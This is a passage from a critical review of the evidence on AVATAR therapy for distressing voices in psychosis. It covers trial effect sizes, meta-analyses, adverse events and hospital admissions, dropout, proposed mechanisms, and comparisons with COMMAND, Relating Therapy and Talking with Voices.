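The opposite happened in the first UK trial, where the comparison group kept improving. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to their patients, more than half of whom still heard voices despite taking clozapine. The benefits of CBT tend not to last in such patients.

The result is encouraging for avatar dialogues, but the CBT patients had only nine sessions, and British guidelines recommend at least 16. Beaudoin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the CBT less effective. They kept the two therapies equally long so that extra time with a therapist could not explain a difference. That is a sensible way to find out which method works better per session, but it doesn't show whether a clinic should replace a full course of CBT. During the pandemic, 36% of the CBT patients had therapy by video link, whereas avatar sessions were always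 in person. This is a smaller concern, because the researchers found no difference in outcome between CBT patients seen remotely and those seen in person.

The advantage was also fairly narrow. Within PSYRATS-AH, the clearest difference at three months was again in how often patients heard voices. The groups did not differ significantly in self-esteem, quality of life or distress from voices. The 0.61 also can't be compared with the figures in the table above, because Beaudoin and colleagues divided by a standard deviation estimated from their statistical model.

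*AVATAR versus cognitive-behavioral therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination* (Hsu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a network meta-analysis of 26 trials and 2,273 participants. This method combines trials that compare two treatments directly with trials that compare each of them with something else, such as usual treatment. AVATAR therapy was ahead of CBT by 0.23 at the end of treatment, which was not significant, and by 0.37 three months later, which was significant (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Hsu, Liang and colleagues urge caution because smaller trials tended to report larger effects and most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. Their search ended in June 2025, too early to include the full Montreal trial, so that trial adds new evidence for the same pattern.

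### All the trials together

Opper and colleagues (2026) pooled eight trials with 978 participants, including both UK trials, the Danish trial and the Montreal pilot. Compared with all the control groups combined, AVATAR therapy reduced the severity of voices by 0.40 at the end of treatment (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.54) and by 0.25 about three months later (0.10 to 0.40). Both effects are small by convention. The second is statistically significant even though none of the three largest trials found a significant difference in severity at follow-up, because each of those trials was too small to estimate a modest effect precisely and pooling gives a more precise estimate. I would not take the later result as proof that the benefit lasts, because only the Montreal pilot followed patients for longer than about three months after treatment.

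 Follow-up that short cannot show what happens after six months or a year.

Opper and colleagues judged two trials, the second UK trial and the Danish one, to have a low risk of bias, and six, including the first UK trial, to have a high risk. The two low-risk trials supplied 63% of the participants, and their results for severity were similar to the overall results at both time points. On their own, though, they showed no significant effect on distress at follow-up. Opper and colleagues have moderate confidence in the estimate for severity at the end of treatment and low confidence in the one at follow-up.

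They also found signs that small trials with disappointing results might be missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowered the first estimate only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. Much of the imbalance came from two very small trials with large effects, the Polish one and an early Canadian one. Both compared the therapy with a waiting list, which makes almost any treatment look good because people on waiting lists tend to improve least.

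An earlier meta-analysis by Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), *AVATAR therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination in patients with psychosis*, combined six trials with 675 participants, not including the Danish trial. It found an average benefit of 2.97 points on PSYRATS-AH, also equivalent to an effect size of 0.40. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues judged quality more strictly, rating none of the six trials as having a low risk of bias. They rated both UK trials moderate, whereas Opper and colleagues rated one low and the other high, so such ratings clearly involve a good deal of judgement.

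### Small effects, new technology and interested researchers

The Mental Elf's commentary argues that the Danish result is too small to matter. The Danish researchers had suggested that a meaningful difference would be three to five points, and they found 2.26. By that standard, only the first UK trial clearly succeeded, and the pooled figure of 2.97 is borderline. Supporters reply that medication has already failed these patients, and that the therapy does about as well as CBT in fewer sessions. Opper and colleagues compare their figure of 0.40 with 0.34 for CBT, which comes from trials whose patients were not specifically treatment-resistant.

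An average can also hide large differences between patients. The widening spread of scores in the first UK trial suggests that some people improved a great deal and others hardly at all. A small average effect would matter less if clinicians could tell in advance who would benefit, but so far they can't. Garety and colleagues expected the therapy to work differently for people whose voices had more distinct personalities, but found no such difference, and no other characteristic they tested reliably predicted who would benefit.

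The pooled follow-up result and the full Montreal trial both suggest some benefit three months after treatment, and the reduction in how often people hear voices has held up in two of the three largest trials. The Mental Elf concludes from the non-significant result at 24 weeks that a lasting effect on severity is unlikely, which is too strong for the same reason that "maintained" was too strong in the second UK trial. It is fair, though, to criticise the research for rarely following people for longer.

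Expectation is harder to rule out, because patients know they are getting something new and impressive. The commentary suggests comparing the therapy with another digital treatment, so that both groups would be equally excited about the technology. None of the main trials did this. Counselling in the first UK trial controlled for time and attention but not for novelty, and Craig and colleagues accepted that a similar therapy without the technology might work just as well.

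Two findings are weak evidence that expectation doesn't explain the whole benefit. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues found almost identical effects with headsets (0.41) and ordinary screens (0.40), although headsets are presumably more exciting. In the full Montreal trial, the avatar group had no advantage a week after treatment, when enthusiasm should have been high, and gained one only later. Neither finding is decisive, since an avatar on a screen is also a novelty and people may stay hopeful for months.

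The people who developed the therapy have also done much of the testing. Leff co-authored the first UK trial, and many of the same researchers ran the second. A company, Avatar Therapy Ltd, has registered the software as a medical device. In Montreal, the psychiatrist who adapted the therapy for virtual reality was a senior member of the team that compared it with CBT, and the team had shortened the CBT to match the avatar therapy. The reviews are not fully independent either. Four of Opper's co-authors had worked on avatar trials, and three people co-authored both 2026 meta-analyses. The Mental Elf commentary's author declares an interest in a rival therapy for voices.

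These connections are common in psychotherapy research, where the people who know a method well enough to test it are often its inventors. The main UK and Danish trials had safeguards against bias, including computerised random assignment and masked interviewers. In the first UK trial, 28 patients revealed which treatment they had received, and a different interviewer took over for all but three of them. The Danish trial is the most useful check because a separate team ran it in another country. It found almost the same difference in points as the second UK trial, so the British result is unlikely to have depended on the developers' involvement.

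### NICE and the AMETHYST trial

In 2024 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service on treatments, recommended that the service use AVATAR therapy while researchers gather more evidence. This was not a full recommendation. It came from an early value assessment, a quick review of promising technologies whose evidence is still incomplete. Garety and colleagues wrote later that year that a full submission would need evidence from routine care on effectiveness, cost, safety and acceptability. Cost could be a serious obstacle, since clinics have to pay for software, equipment, and the training and supervision of therapists. In the Danish trial, almost half of the patients had a technical problem in at least one session.

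The AMETHYST trial in Australia is comparing AVATAR therapy with CBT. Opper and colleagues' pooled analysis did not include its results, and in September 2026 Beaudoin and colleagues still described their own trial as the first comparison with CBT large enough to give a reliable answer in treatment-resistant schizophrenia. In that trial, run in Montreal, the two therapies were level at the end of treatment and the avatar group was ahead three months later. AMETHYST could show whether another team finds the same pattern.

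## Who gets worse during these dialogues?

The average patient in these trials improved, but some got worse, at least for a time. Opper and colleagues report that 52 of the 140 patients assigned to avatar therapy in the Danish trial (37%) had more trouble with their voices during the early sessions, and that this gradually eased as therapy continued. Christensen and colleagues describe 37% as the peak, reached at the third session, so the share who got worse at some point may be higher. Voices also fluctuate without therapy, so some of these patients would probably have got worse for a few weeks anyway.

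Two difficult weeks may be acceptable if the person hears fewer threats later. Hospital admissions and self-harm are much more serious, and it is less clear how often the therapy causes them.

### Why the first sessions are hard

Therapists expect some distress. As in other exposure therapies, patients face something they fear for long enough to learn that the harm they expect doesn't come. Someone who has coped for years by ignoring a voice is likely to feel worse when a therapist first speaks its insults aloud. The distress usually fades with practice. Two of the trials that Opper and colleagues reviewed found that patients' anxiety during sessions fell as the therapy went on.

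The distress seems to come from meeting the voice, and probably not from the headset itself. Christensen and colleagues point to a trial that used virtual reality to treat anxiety, in which only 5% of participants reported worse voices.

*It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* (Rutter-Eley, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people from the second UK trial, 18 of whom had found the avatar hard to adjust to. Charlotte (all names are pseudonyms) called her first session "probably one of the most difficult days of my life", but she finished the therapy and felt more in control. Stephen felt almost nothing while he talked to the avatar, but his voices affected him badly as soon as the session ended. He took this as a reason to keep going. For Gabriel, the avatar's face and voice merged with other things he was seeing and hearing. He later said this had helped him connect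 the avatar with his voices, but the same experience might frighten someone else into leaving.

Voices may also turn against the therapy. Most of the ten Danish patients Christensen and colleagues interviewed said their voices had mocked it, told them to quit, or grown angrier. One patient's voice grew so threatening that the patient went into hospital, then came back and finished the sessions. Another took a sedative after every session, on the advice of staff outside the trial, to get through the expected flare-up. Voices can also get worse after the therapy ends. Asim, in the UK study, did well for a while, but then his voice "came back angrier", and he needed an extra session to regain control.

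Therapists have to distinguish this kind of distress from deterioration while it is happening. Expected distress tends to follow a dialogue, last from half an hour to a few days, and ease over the course of the therapy. Deterioration lasts longer or spreads into the rest of the person's life. Garety and colleagues recorded an adverse event when a patient's distress rose significantly and disrupted daily life so much that the clinical team had to step in. They did not count distress that the trial's own staff could manage.

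Suppose Martin hears the voice more loudly for two evenings after his second session, but still eats, sleeps and turns up the following week. Anna would probably continue the dialogues more slowly. If he stopped eating because the voice now said his food was poisoned, or felt he had to obey an order to hurt himself, she would stop the dialogues and call his clinical team.

Real cases can be harder to interpret. One Danish therapist described a woman who heard her father's voice and, for three weeks, felt him physically holding her in a vice. The therapist and her supervisor thought they should stop, but the woman wanted to continue. The voice eventually disappeared, though nobody could have known at the time that the worsening was temporary.

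### Hospital admissions in the Danish trial

Smith and colleagues report six serious events that might have been related to the therapy: five hospital admissions for worse voices and one episode of self-harm. Nobody died. According to The Mental Elf, the patient who self-harmed had a history of repeated self-injury. Suicide attempts were about equally common in both groups, and the researchers considered none of them related to the trial.

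The Mental Elf also reports a more worrying figure. During the 12 weeks of treatment, 30% of the avatar group (about 42 people) were admitted to a psychiatric ward, compared with 22% of the control group (about 29). A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that the therapy's true effect could be anywhere from a 2-percentage-point decrease in the admission rate to an 18-point increase. The difference could therefore be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a substantial increase in admissions.

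If the therapy caused the whole gap, it led to about 11 extra admissions, roughly twice as many as the five the researchers linked to it. Looking at cases one by one can easily miss such harm, because when a patient who often goes into hospital does so again, nothing about the admission shows whether it would have happened without the therapy. Smith and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News, were reassured by how few serious events there were among people who had heard voices for 15 years on average, and for whom admissions and self-harm were "not uncommon occurrences". But a few extra events are harder to notice when such events are already common.

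It also matters who makes the judgement. In their protocol, Smith and colleagues said they did not expect any adverse events, and they had no independent data monitoring committee. The group managing the trial monitored safety itself, although neither the funder nor the software company took part. The Mental Elf criticises the trial for leaving it unclear how thoroughly the researchers collected and analysed the safety data.

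Women reported more adverse events than men, including more psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts, and more sickness from the headset. This might mean that the therapy is harder on women, or only that the women in the trial were already at higher risk. Telling which would require comparing women who had the therapy with women in the control group, which The Mental Elf does not do.

### Serious events in the second UK trial

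Garety and colleagues had an independent committee and recorded 58 serious events, a category that mainly covers deaths, threats to life, hospital admissions and other events an investigator considered medically significant. More than half happened in the group that had the long form of the therapy.

| Type of event | Usual treatment (115 people) | Short form (116) | Long form (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
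| Psychiatric admission | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Referral to a crisis team | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Other psychological event | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical illness, including admissions | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Violent incident (patient accused) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** | **30** |

The chair of the committee decided whether the trial had caused each event, answering yes, no or possibly. The chair mainly considered whether the event happened close in time to the therapy and whether something else could explain it. "Possibly" meant that the chair could neither show a link nor rule one out.

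The chair rated no event as related and six as possibly related. Of those six, one was in the short-form group and five were in the long-form group. Five were hospital admissions and the other involved a crisis team. All six happened around the time of the therapy, but in each case the clinical team also identified another plausible cause, such as stress or substance use.

The committee judged both deaths unrelated to the therapy. One was the suicide of a person with a long history of admissions for suicidality, who had been drinking more. Nobody could establish a definite cause for the other, but a separate review by the patient's health service trust found no evidence of a link with the therapy. Even if neither death was related to the treatment, there was about a one in nine chance that both would occur in the long-form group.

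In total, 28 people (25%) in the long-form group had at least one serious event, compared with 14 (12%) in each of the other groups. A rough calculation suggests that the difference from usual treatment is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Garety and colleagues mention physical illness as part of the explanation, but it accounts for only four of the 16 extra events.

Their main explanation is that more sessions gave staff more chances to hear about problems. A patient with 12 appointments has 12 occasions to mention a night in a crisis unit. A therapist who notices a patient struggling may also call in a crisis team, which adds an event to the count but may prevent a worse one. The figures for psychiatric admissions fit this explanation. Trial coordinators checked every participant's clinical notes at the end, so admissions were hard to miss, and they were almost equal across the three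 groups.

Extra monitoring may be only part of the explanation, because patients who had the short form also saw a therapist regularly, yet had no more serious events than patients who had usual treatment. Garety and colleagues think the long form's trauma work may have caused some of the temporary, less serious worsening in that group. It could have contributed to the serious events too, but the trial can't separate the effect of trauma work from the effect of more sessions.

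Garety and colleagues conclude that the therapy "was safe". The evidence supports this reasonably well for the short form. The conclusion is less accurate for the long form, where the committee found no event clearly caused by the therapy, but the higher total of events still needs an explanation.

The other trials add little because their researchers reported harms in different ways. Opper and colleagues found that researchers in three of them, including the first UK trial, attributed no adverse events to the treatment. In the small Polish trial, one of the 14 patients who received avatar therapy went into hospital, but the researchers did not report whether the therapy had contributed.

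### People who stopped

Across the eight trials, about 24% of patients given avatar therapy did not finish it. The dropout rate in the control groups averaged 18%, but only five trials reported it. When Opper and colleagues compared the groups directly, the risk of dropping out was almost identical (risk ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference).

In the second UK trial, 82% of patients completed the short form of the therapy, compared with 58% for the long form. Completing the short form took only four sessions, but a long-form patient who left after nine did not count as completing it, despite attending more sessions than anyone in the short-form group. Slightly fewer long-form patients never attended (10% against 15%). The difference in completion came from patients who started and then stopped, 37 in the long form and four in the short.

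Garety and colleagues suspect that the trauma work put some people off. A longer course also leaves more time for other problems to interfere. Mai Su, who completed the short form, was glad not to have been given 12 weeks because she had so many other problems.

Rutter-Eley and colleagues interviewed three people who had stopped, all from the long-form group. Only one, Grace, left because the dialogues were too distressing. Her five dialogues brought back memories she had pushed away. She cried at home at night and thought, "I just can't cope with this." She still felt she had benefited from the sessions she attended.

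The other two left before their first dialogue. James felt that his mental health team had pushed him into the trial, and he said the computer-generated head "freaked me out". Alexander, who is autistic, felt no connection with the avatar he had helped to make and said it was like talking to a stranger. But his therapist's kindness had convinced him that people cared, and he left feeling able to work on his own recovery. Stopping can therefore be a sign of harm, a poor match or even progress, and a drop-out rate counts all three together.

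In the Danish trial, 79% of patients finished, and most of those who withdrew left after their first session in virtual reality. Therapists blamed the intensity of the therapy. One recalled a patient who found it too confrontational and preferred to adjust their medication. In a small Canadian trial, all four people who dropped out left because their anxiety got worse in the early sessions.

Three interviews are very few when 69 people in the UK trial did not complete the therapy. Christensen and colleagues interviewed no one who had dropped out. Researchers therefore know least about the people most likely to have had a bad experience. Some of those who finished suggested ways to prepare new patients, such as showing them a short video of a dialogue before they decide whether to take part.

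### People the trials left out

The second UK trial excluded people who were in crisis or unable to consent. The Danish trial also required consent and, for anyone taking antipsychotics, four weeks on stable medication. It excluded people with current substance dependence or an organic brain disorder. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the safety results do not apply to the people for whom a frightening conversation might be most dangerous. Someone too unwell to understand the consent form may also not understand that a therapist is speaking as the avatar, and could take its threats as real.

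Some patients did become acutely unwell after they had started, but neither trial tested what happens when someone begins the therapy in a crisis.

Most participants had also had symptoms for years. Those in the UK trial had been in contact with mental health services for about 13 years on average. Smith and colleagues suggest that future studies include people in their first episode of psychosis and people who have never taken antipsychotics. Nearly everyone in the UK trial was on medication, so the trial offers little evidence about the safety of the dialogues without medication. Participants in both trials also had a psychiatric team looking after them between sessions, so neither trial can show how safe the dialogues would be for someone without one.

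## Why would talking back to a voice help, and is the avatar needed?

Nobody yet knows which part of AVATAR therapy helps. This matters because the early sessions can be frightening and the software costs money. If most of the benefit comes from one part, clinics could keep that part and drop the rest. The table lists the main explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
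|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The patient faces the voice and nothing terrible follows | Fear falls from one dialogue to the next, and then in daily life |
| Power | The patient answers back and the avatar gives way | The voice seems weaker, and the patient stands up to it more |
| Acceptance | The patient learns to let the voice talk without fighting or obeying it | The patient gets on with life even while the voice is there |
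| Self-esteem | The patient stops believing the insults | Self-esteem rises, and distress falls with it |
| Past trauma | The patient connects the voice with past abuse and answers the abuser | Trauma symptoms ease, especially with the long form |
| Trust | Someone else hears the voice and takes it seriously | Patients who trust their therapist more improve more, with or without an avatar |

If trust explains most of the benefit, a good therapist could help as much without an avatar, and perhaps without addressing the voice at all.

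### Does facing the voice reduce fear?

Martin might expect the man to punish him for answering back. If he answers back every week and goes home unharmed, the threat should lose its force. Ward and colleagues think the early dialogues work partly this way.

Patients' anxiety falls over the course of the dialogues. *Using Virtual Reality Social Environments to Promote Outcomes' Generalization of AVATAR Therapy* (Rus-Calafell, Ehrbar and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which it fell most clearly after the first three sessions. Patients' sense of being with the voice held steady, so their anxiety did not fall just because the avatar became less convincing.

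But patients may also be calmer in later sessions because the avatar is nicer to them, as it starts to concede after two or three sessions. Therapists also adjust the dialogues to the patient. Christensen and colleagues report that therapists in the Danish trial changed the pace or length of the exposure for 29% of patients because of anxiety. The most frightened patients may also have left, which could lower the average anxiety in later sessions even if nobody became calmer. In the first UK trial, all 22 people who withdrew had gone by the end of the third session.

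A better test is whether patients are less afraid of the voice at home or in the street.

### The daily-life phone study

Patients in the second UK trial could join a study that asked about their voices during the day, so they didn't have to remember a whole week. Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, used a phone app to prompt them ten times a day for six days at a time, before treatment, at 16 weeks and at 28 weeks. At each prompt, patients reported whether their main voice was present, absent or "not there but on my mind". If it was present or on their mind, they rated statements about it from 1 to 7, such as whether it was stronger than them.

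Patients who had the long form were less upset by the voice when it was present than patients who had usual treatment, by 0.72 points at 16 weeks and 0.86 at 28 weeks. This result is more encouraging than the interview ratings, in which the difference in distress was no longer significant at 28 weeks. The short form made no significant difference to how upsetting the voice was.

On the measure of power, patients who had either form rated the voice as about one point less strong, relative to themselves, at both follow-ups, but only when it was on their mind and not speaking. While it was speaking, there was no significant difference. Martin might feel sure in his kitchen that he is stronger than the man, then lose that confidence when the man starts talking. Long-form patients did feel more in control of the voice even when it was present, but only at 16 weeks.

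Neither form made patients more likely to say they were standing up to the voice. Edwards and colleagues had predicted that patients would practise assertiveness with the avatar and then use it in daily life, and this result counts against that. They now suggest that arguing with a voice in the street can keep a person's attention on it, and that therapists instead encourage patients to take control of what they do. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The skill may also not transfer well from the clinic.

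Rus-Calafell and colleagues are trying to improve that transfer by adding three sessions in which the patient wears a headset and enters a virtual waiting room or supermarket. The patient has to make an appointment or ask staff for help while the therapist triggers the avatar's voice. So far they have described this version in one patient, who became less distressed by her voice in daily life.

The phone study also found no difference in how often the voice was present when the app prompted patients. In interviews, patients given the long form of the therapy had reported hearing voices less often, which had looked like one of its more durable benefits. Edwards and colleagues point out that the two measures are very different, but the result is still a reason to be less confident that the voices really became less frequent.

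The study has other weaknesses. Only 200 of the trial's 345 patients took part, and a third of those gave answers only before treatment. Participants answered about 40% of the prompts. The finding about power at 28 weeks is based on 301 answers across all three groups.

The study provides almost no information about fear itself, because its anxiety measure appears unreliable. The researchers combined four ratings into one score and reported reliability figures for it of less than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Anxiety while the voice was present did not differ between groups, which seems to count against exposure, but if those figures are right, the score could easily have missed a real improvement.

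### Power and acceptance

The full trial measured beliefs about voices with questionnaires. The table shows Garety and colleagues' effect sizes relative to usual treatment, calculated using the spread of scores at the start of the trial. An asterisk marks differences that met the trial's threshold for significance.

| Measure | Short form, 16 weeks | Short form, 28 weeks | Long form, 16 weeks | Long form, 28 weeks |
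|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the voice | 0.49* | 0.41* | 0.56* | 0.58* |
| Acting on one's own values despite the voice | 0.22* | 0.25* | 0.36* | 0.31* |
| Power of the voice compared with the patient | 0.28* | 0.14 | 0.29* | 0.25* |
| Omnipotence | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.36* |

Acceptance of voices improved most consistently. This is surprising because therapists spend the first sessions teaching patients to answer back, and only a minority of patients in the first UK trial had clearly practised letting taunts pass. Greater acceptance might explain why patients in the phone study were not standing up to their voices more, since someone who can let a voice talk has less need to argue with it.

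Acceptance doesn't seem to be enough to keep distress down, however. At 28 weeks, acceptance was still higher, but the advantage in reducing distress had shrunk and was no longer significant. Patients rated their own acceptance, so their expectations may also have raised the scores.

The evidence on power is weaker. Omnipotence improved significantly only with the long form and only at 28 weeks, too late to explain a drop in distress that had already happened by 16 weeks. The contrast between the two forms is also less clear than it sounds, because the short form narrowly missed significance (p = 0.038, against a threshold of 0.035).

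Patients did feel stronger relative to the voice by 16 weeks. Perhaps they first come to see themselves as stronger and only later see the voice as weaker, though the differences between the two measures are too small to be sure. Their belief that the voice was malevolent hardly changed, with effect sizes of 0.10 or less. Martin could therefore become less sure that the man can hurt him but still think he wants to.

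Results from other trials are mixed. Belief in the voice's omnipotence fell in the first UK trial, but the Danish researchers found no significant change in the voice's perceived power. In their 2025 meta-analysis, Hsu and colleagues found that AVATAR therapy reduced distress without significantly changing beliefs about voices. If the therapy worked mainly by changing those beliefs, they should have changed too.

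### Self-esteem and past trauma

Work on self-esteem looks convincing in individual cases. Ward and colleagues describe Claire, who heard a demonic voice and saw a black line around her body, which she took as a sign that she was evil. She was ashamed of a thought she'd had while her mother was dying, and of not being there when she died. In the dialogues, Claire told the avatar that she was a good person and a loving daughter. Over time she felt more in control of the voice, and the black line disappeared.

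The trials offer little support for this explanation. Patients in the first UK trial and the full Montreal trial did not gain more self-esteem than the comparison groups, and Garety and colleagues did not report a self-esteem score. Patients interviewed in the Danish trial did describe a greater sense of self-worth. Questionnaires may miss a change that matters to the person, but everyone interviewed had stayed with the therapy.

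The trauma explanation has a similar problem. If working on past abuse were what helped, the long form, which includes that work, should have improved trauma symptoms more. At 16 weeks neither form had significantly reduced them, and the estimated effects were slightly smaller with the long form (0.22 and 0.10 on the two scales, compared with 0.25 and 0.12).

A patient might still come to understand a voice differently without having fewer flashbacks. Laura, the patient who tried the added headset sessions, heard an abusive voice called Conrad. After her third session, she had a crisis following an argument with her partner and told the therapist that her partner abused her. She saw that Conrad treated her in much the same way, and that she believed she deserved it from both. This may have helped her stand up to Conrad, but the therapist had also supported her through the crisis and offered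 to contact other services, so we can't tell from her case which of these made the difference.

The long form did better than usual treatment on delusions and well-being at both follow-ups. This fits the idea that personal history matters, but also the simpler idea that 12 sessions help more than six.

### What would show that a change caused the improvement?

A change that accompanies improvement doesn't have to be its cause. If the voice Martin hears goes quiet for some other reason, he may feel less afraid, think the man is weaker and find him easier to accept. His scores on all three would improve together, even though none of these changes made the voice go quiet.

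Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change, such as seeing the voice as less powerful. Ideally, they measure that change before the outcome to make the order clear. Even then, they can't prove that this change caused the outcome, because they randomly assign the treatment but not the change. Something else could affect both the change and the outcome.

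Garety and colleagues planned mediation analyses of anxiety, empowerment and acceptance for the second UK trial, but in December 2025 Edwards and colleagues still described these as future work. For now, explanations of how AVATAR therapy works rest on changes that happened at about the same time.

The closest evidence comes from *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance* (Birchwood, Dunn and colleagues, 2017), which tested a therapy with no avatar. Its 197 patients heard voices that ordered them to do harmful things, and they had recently obeyed such an order or were trying to appease a voice they feared. All of them took antipsychotics. Half were offered up to 25 sessions of cognitive therapy over nine months on top of usual treatment, and the rest had usual treatment alone.

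The therapy targeted only the voice's power. Therapist and patient tested whether the patient really had no control over the voice, whether it really knew everything, and whether it could carry out its threats if the patient disobeyed. A therapist might ask Martin to write down what the man predicts each morning and check it each night. This is purely examining, because nobody speaks as the voice.

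By 18 months, 28% of the therapy group had fully obeyed a serious harmful command, compared with 46% of the usual-treatment group. That is about one fewer person obeying for every six treated. The researchers also interviewed a carer or someone else who knew the patient, so this outcome relied less on the patient's own account than most outcomes in this field.

Birchwood and colleagues then tested whether seeing the voice as less powerful at nine months explained why fewer patients had obeyed by 18 months. They expressed the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and lower numbers mean less obedience:

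- The whole effect of the therapy was 0.40.
- The part that passed through the power of the voice was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.94).
- The part that did not was 0.53 (0.22 to 1.50).

The two parts multiply to give the whole effect (0.76 × 0.53 = 0.40). On a logarithmic scale, where the parts add instead, power accounts for about 30% of the effect. The paper's abstract describes the indirect effect as "fully explained" by power, and a later review, *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations*, repeats the phrase. Readers could easily think this means that power explains the entire benefit, which the numbers don't support. The rest of the effect could be large or absent because the estimate is so imprecise, and Birchwood and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other effects of the therapy.

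The result also held only for the full seven-question questionnaire. When the researchers used just the one question directly about power, they could not show that the answers explained any of the effect. This may be because one question is a less precise measure than seven.

Distress fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though the therapy group came to see their voices as less powerful. In the second UK avatar trial, distress fell before belief in the voices' omnipotence did. Distress and belief in a voice's power are closely correlated across patients, but these results suggest that changing one doesn't reliably change the other. Weakening the belief may do more to stop people obeying a voice than to relieve their distress.

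### Talking to a voice without an avatar

Two other therapies include a dialogue with the voice but need no software.

Relating Therapy treats a difficult voice much like a difficult person. According to *Relating to the Speaker behind the Voice*, the patient first looks at how they tend to respond to the voice, perhaps by giving in or shouting back, and whether they do the same with other people. They then choose one relationship and one thing the voice says, such as "you're useless", and examine whether the remark is accurate. Finally, they practise an assertive but respectful answer.

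The practice takes place in role-play or with an empty chair, as *A systematic review of relational-based therapies for the treatment of auditory hallucinations* explains. Martin would imagine the man sitting in the chair and tell him, "I've heard your warning, and I'll decide for myself when to go out." Anna would sit beside Martin and help him find the words.

The evidence for relating therapy is very limited. Hayward, Strauss and Bogen-Johnston (2014), in *Relating therapy for voices (the R2V study)*, planned a pilot trial in which 15 patients would get 16 weekly sessions and 15 would get only their usual treatment. A later review, *Talk-based approaches to support people who are distressed by their experience*, found just two quantitative studies of the therapy, with 34 participants in total. That is enough to show that patients will try the therapy, but not enough to show how well it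 works.

In Talking with Voices, the therapist questions the voice directly, and the patient repeats its answers word for word. Anna might ask the man what he thinks would happen if Martin went to the shop. If the man said that Martin would get hurt, Anna could ask the man how long he had been worried about that.

The tone is very different from that of the early avatar dialogues. Therapists regard a hostile voice as a part of the person that may be expressing old pain or trying to protect them. They ask its permission to talk, speak to it politely and aim for a more peaceful relationship. Critics say AVATAR therapy treats the voice as an enemy. Ward and colleagues respond that some of its dialogues also end in compassion, and that telling an abuser to leave can be liberating for some people.

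In Talking with Voices, patients prepare before the dialogue begins. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of a novel dialogical therapy* (Longden, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a course of up to 26 sessions. About the first 11 cover coping skills and what the voices might represent. Before any dialogue, therapist and patient agree on a signal for stopping it. Later, the patient may learn to set a time for the voice to talk, or to use a short reply between sessions.

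In the first randomised trial of this version, *A psychological intervention for engaging dialogically with auditory hallucinations (Talking With Voices)*, Longden, Corstens and colleagues (2022) assigned 24 patients in north-west England to the therapy and 26 to usual treatment alone. The trial was meant to test whether the therapy was practical, not whether it worked. Of the 24 patients, 21 attended at least eight sessions, and 18 of those had at least one dialogue. Patients in the therapy group came to see their voices as more benevolent and engaged with them more positively, but these were the only two of 20 clinical measures for which the confidence interval excluded zero. General symptoms of psychosis did not differ between the groups.

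Four people in the therapy group had serious adverse events, compared with eight in the other group. One patient died by suicide after two sessions. The researchers judged that none of the serious events were related to the trial.

A second trial should give a much better answer. It was open to people with any serious mental health diagnosis, not only schizophrenia, at four English sites. The main outcome is personal recovery, which patients rate themselves at eight months. The Psychosis Research Unit in Manchester, which runs the trial, reports that it recruited 309 people, against a target of 296, and has finished analysing the data. It had not posted the results by early December 2026. Eleanor Longden, who leads the trial, will present them in a webinar on 9 December, according to *Talking With Voices II* (2026), an announcement by ISPS-US, an American organisation concerned with psychological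 approaches to psychosis.

The team also plans a mediation analysis to test whether any benefit comes from changes in beliefs about voices, ways of relating to them, dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) and negative beliefs about oneself. Because the comparison is with usual treatment, even a good result would not show that talking to the voice caused the benefit.

### What the avatar might add

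The avatar makes the voice feel present, which could matter for exposure because an empty chair may not provoke enough fear for patients to learn much. Christensen and colleagues mention earlier research that linked outcomes to falling anxiety combined with a strong sense of presence. Some patients who stopped the therapy in the second UK trial said the avatar hadn't seemed real enough. But more technology doesn't appear to bring more benefit, as headsets have done no better than ordinary screens.

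The avatar also lets the therapist control what the voice says. Anna can have it back down when Martin is ready. In Talking with Voices, she can only ask questions, and the voice may answer with another threat. With an empty chair, Martin has to imagine any concession himself. If hearing the voice back down is an important part of what helps, the avatar should work better than either other method.

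COMMAND shows that therapy can change how powerful a voice seems and how patients respond to it without anyone playing the voice, so an avatar isn't necessary for every benefit. None of these trials tested whether an avatar makes dialogue more effective, and that is still unknown.

### How much could attention explain?

All these therapies offer regular time with a trained person who wants to know what the voice says, which usual treatment often lacks. That alone could help a good deal. As a teenager, Laura told the staff of her foster home that she could hear a child crying. She felt dismissed, and became reluctant to talk about her voices even to health professionals. In her early avatar sessions, she told Conrad things she had not yet told the therapist, who was listening.

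All 19 patients interviewed by Rutter-Eley and colleagues described a strong bond with their therapist, which often made the first dialogues easier to bear. Trust may therefore make exposure possible, as well as being an alternative explanation for the benefit. The bond didn't keep everyone in treatment, since the three patients who had dropped out described it too. Because everyone reported a strong bond, the interviews can't show whether patients with a stronger one improved more.

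The counselling group in the first UK trial kept improving, which is some of the best evidence that attention itself helps. The short form's benefits for anxiety and mood also outlasted its significant effect on distress from voices, a pattern that general support could easily produce.

Differences between therapists are weaker evidence. Garety and colleagues estimated that they accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation in distress, so it made little difference which therapist a patient had. But all the therapists had similar training and close supervision, so they may have been equally good listeners.

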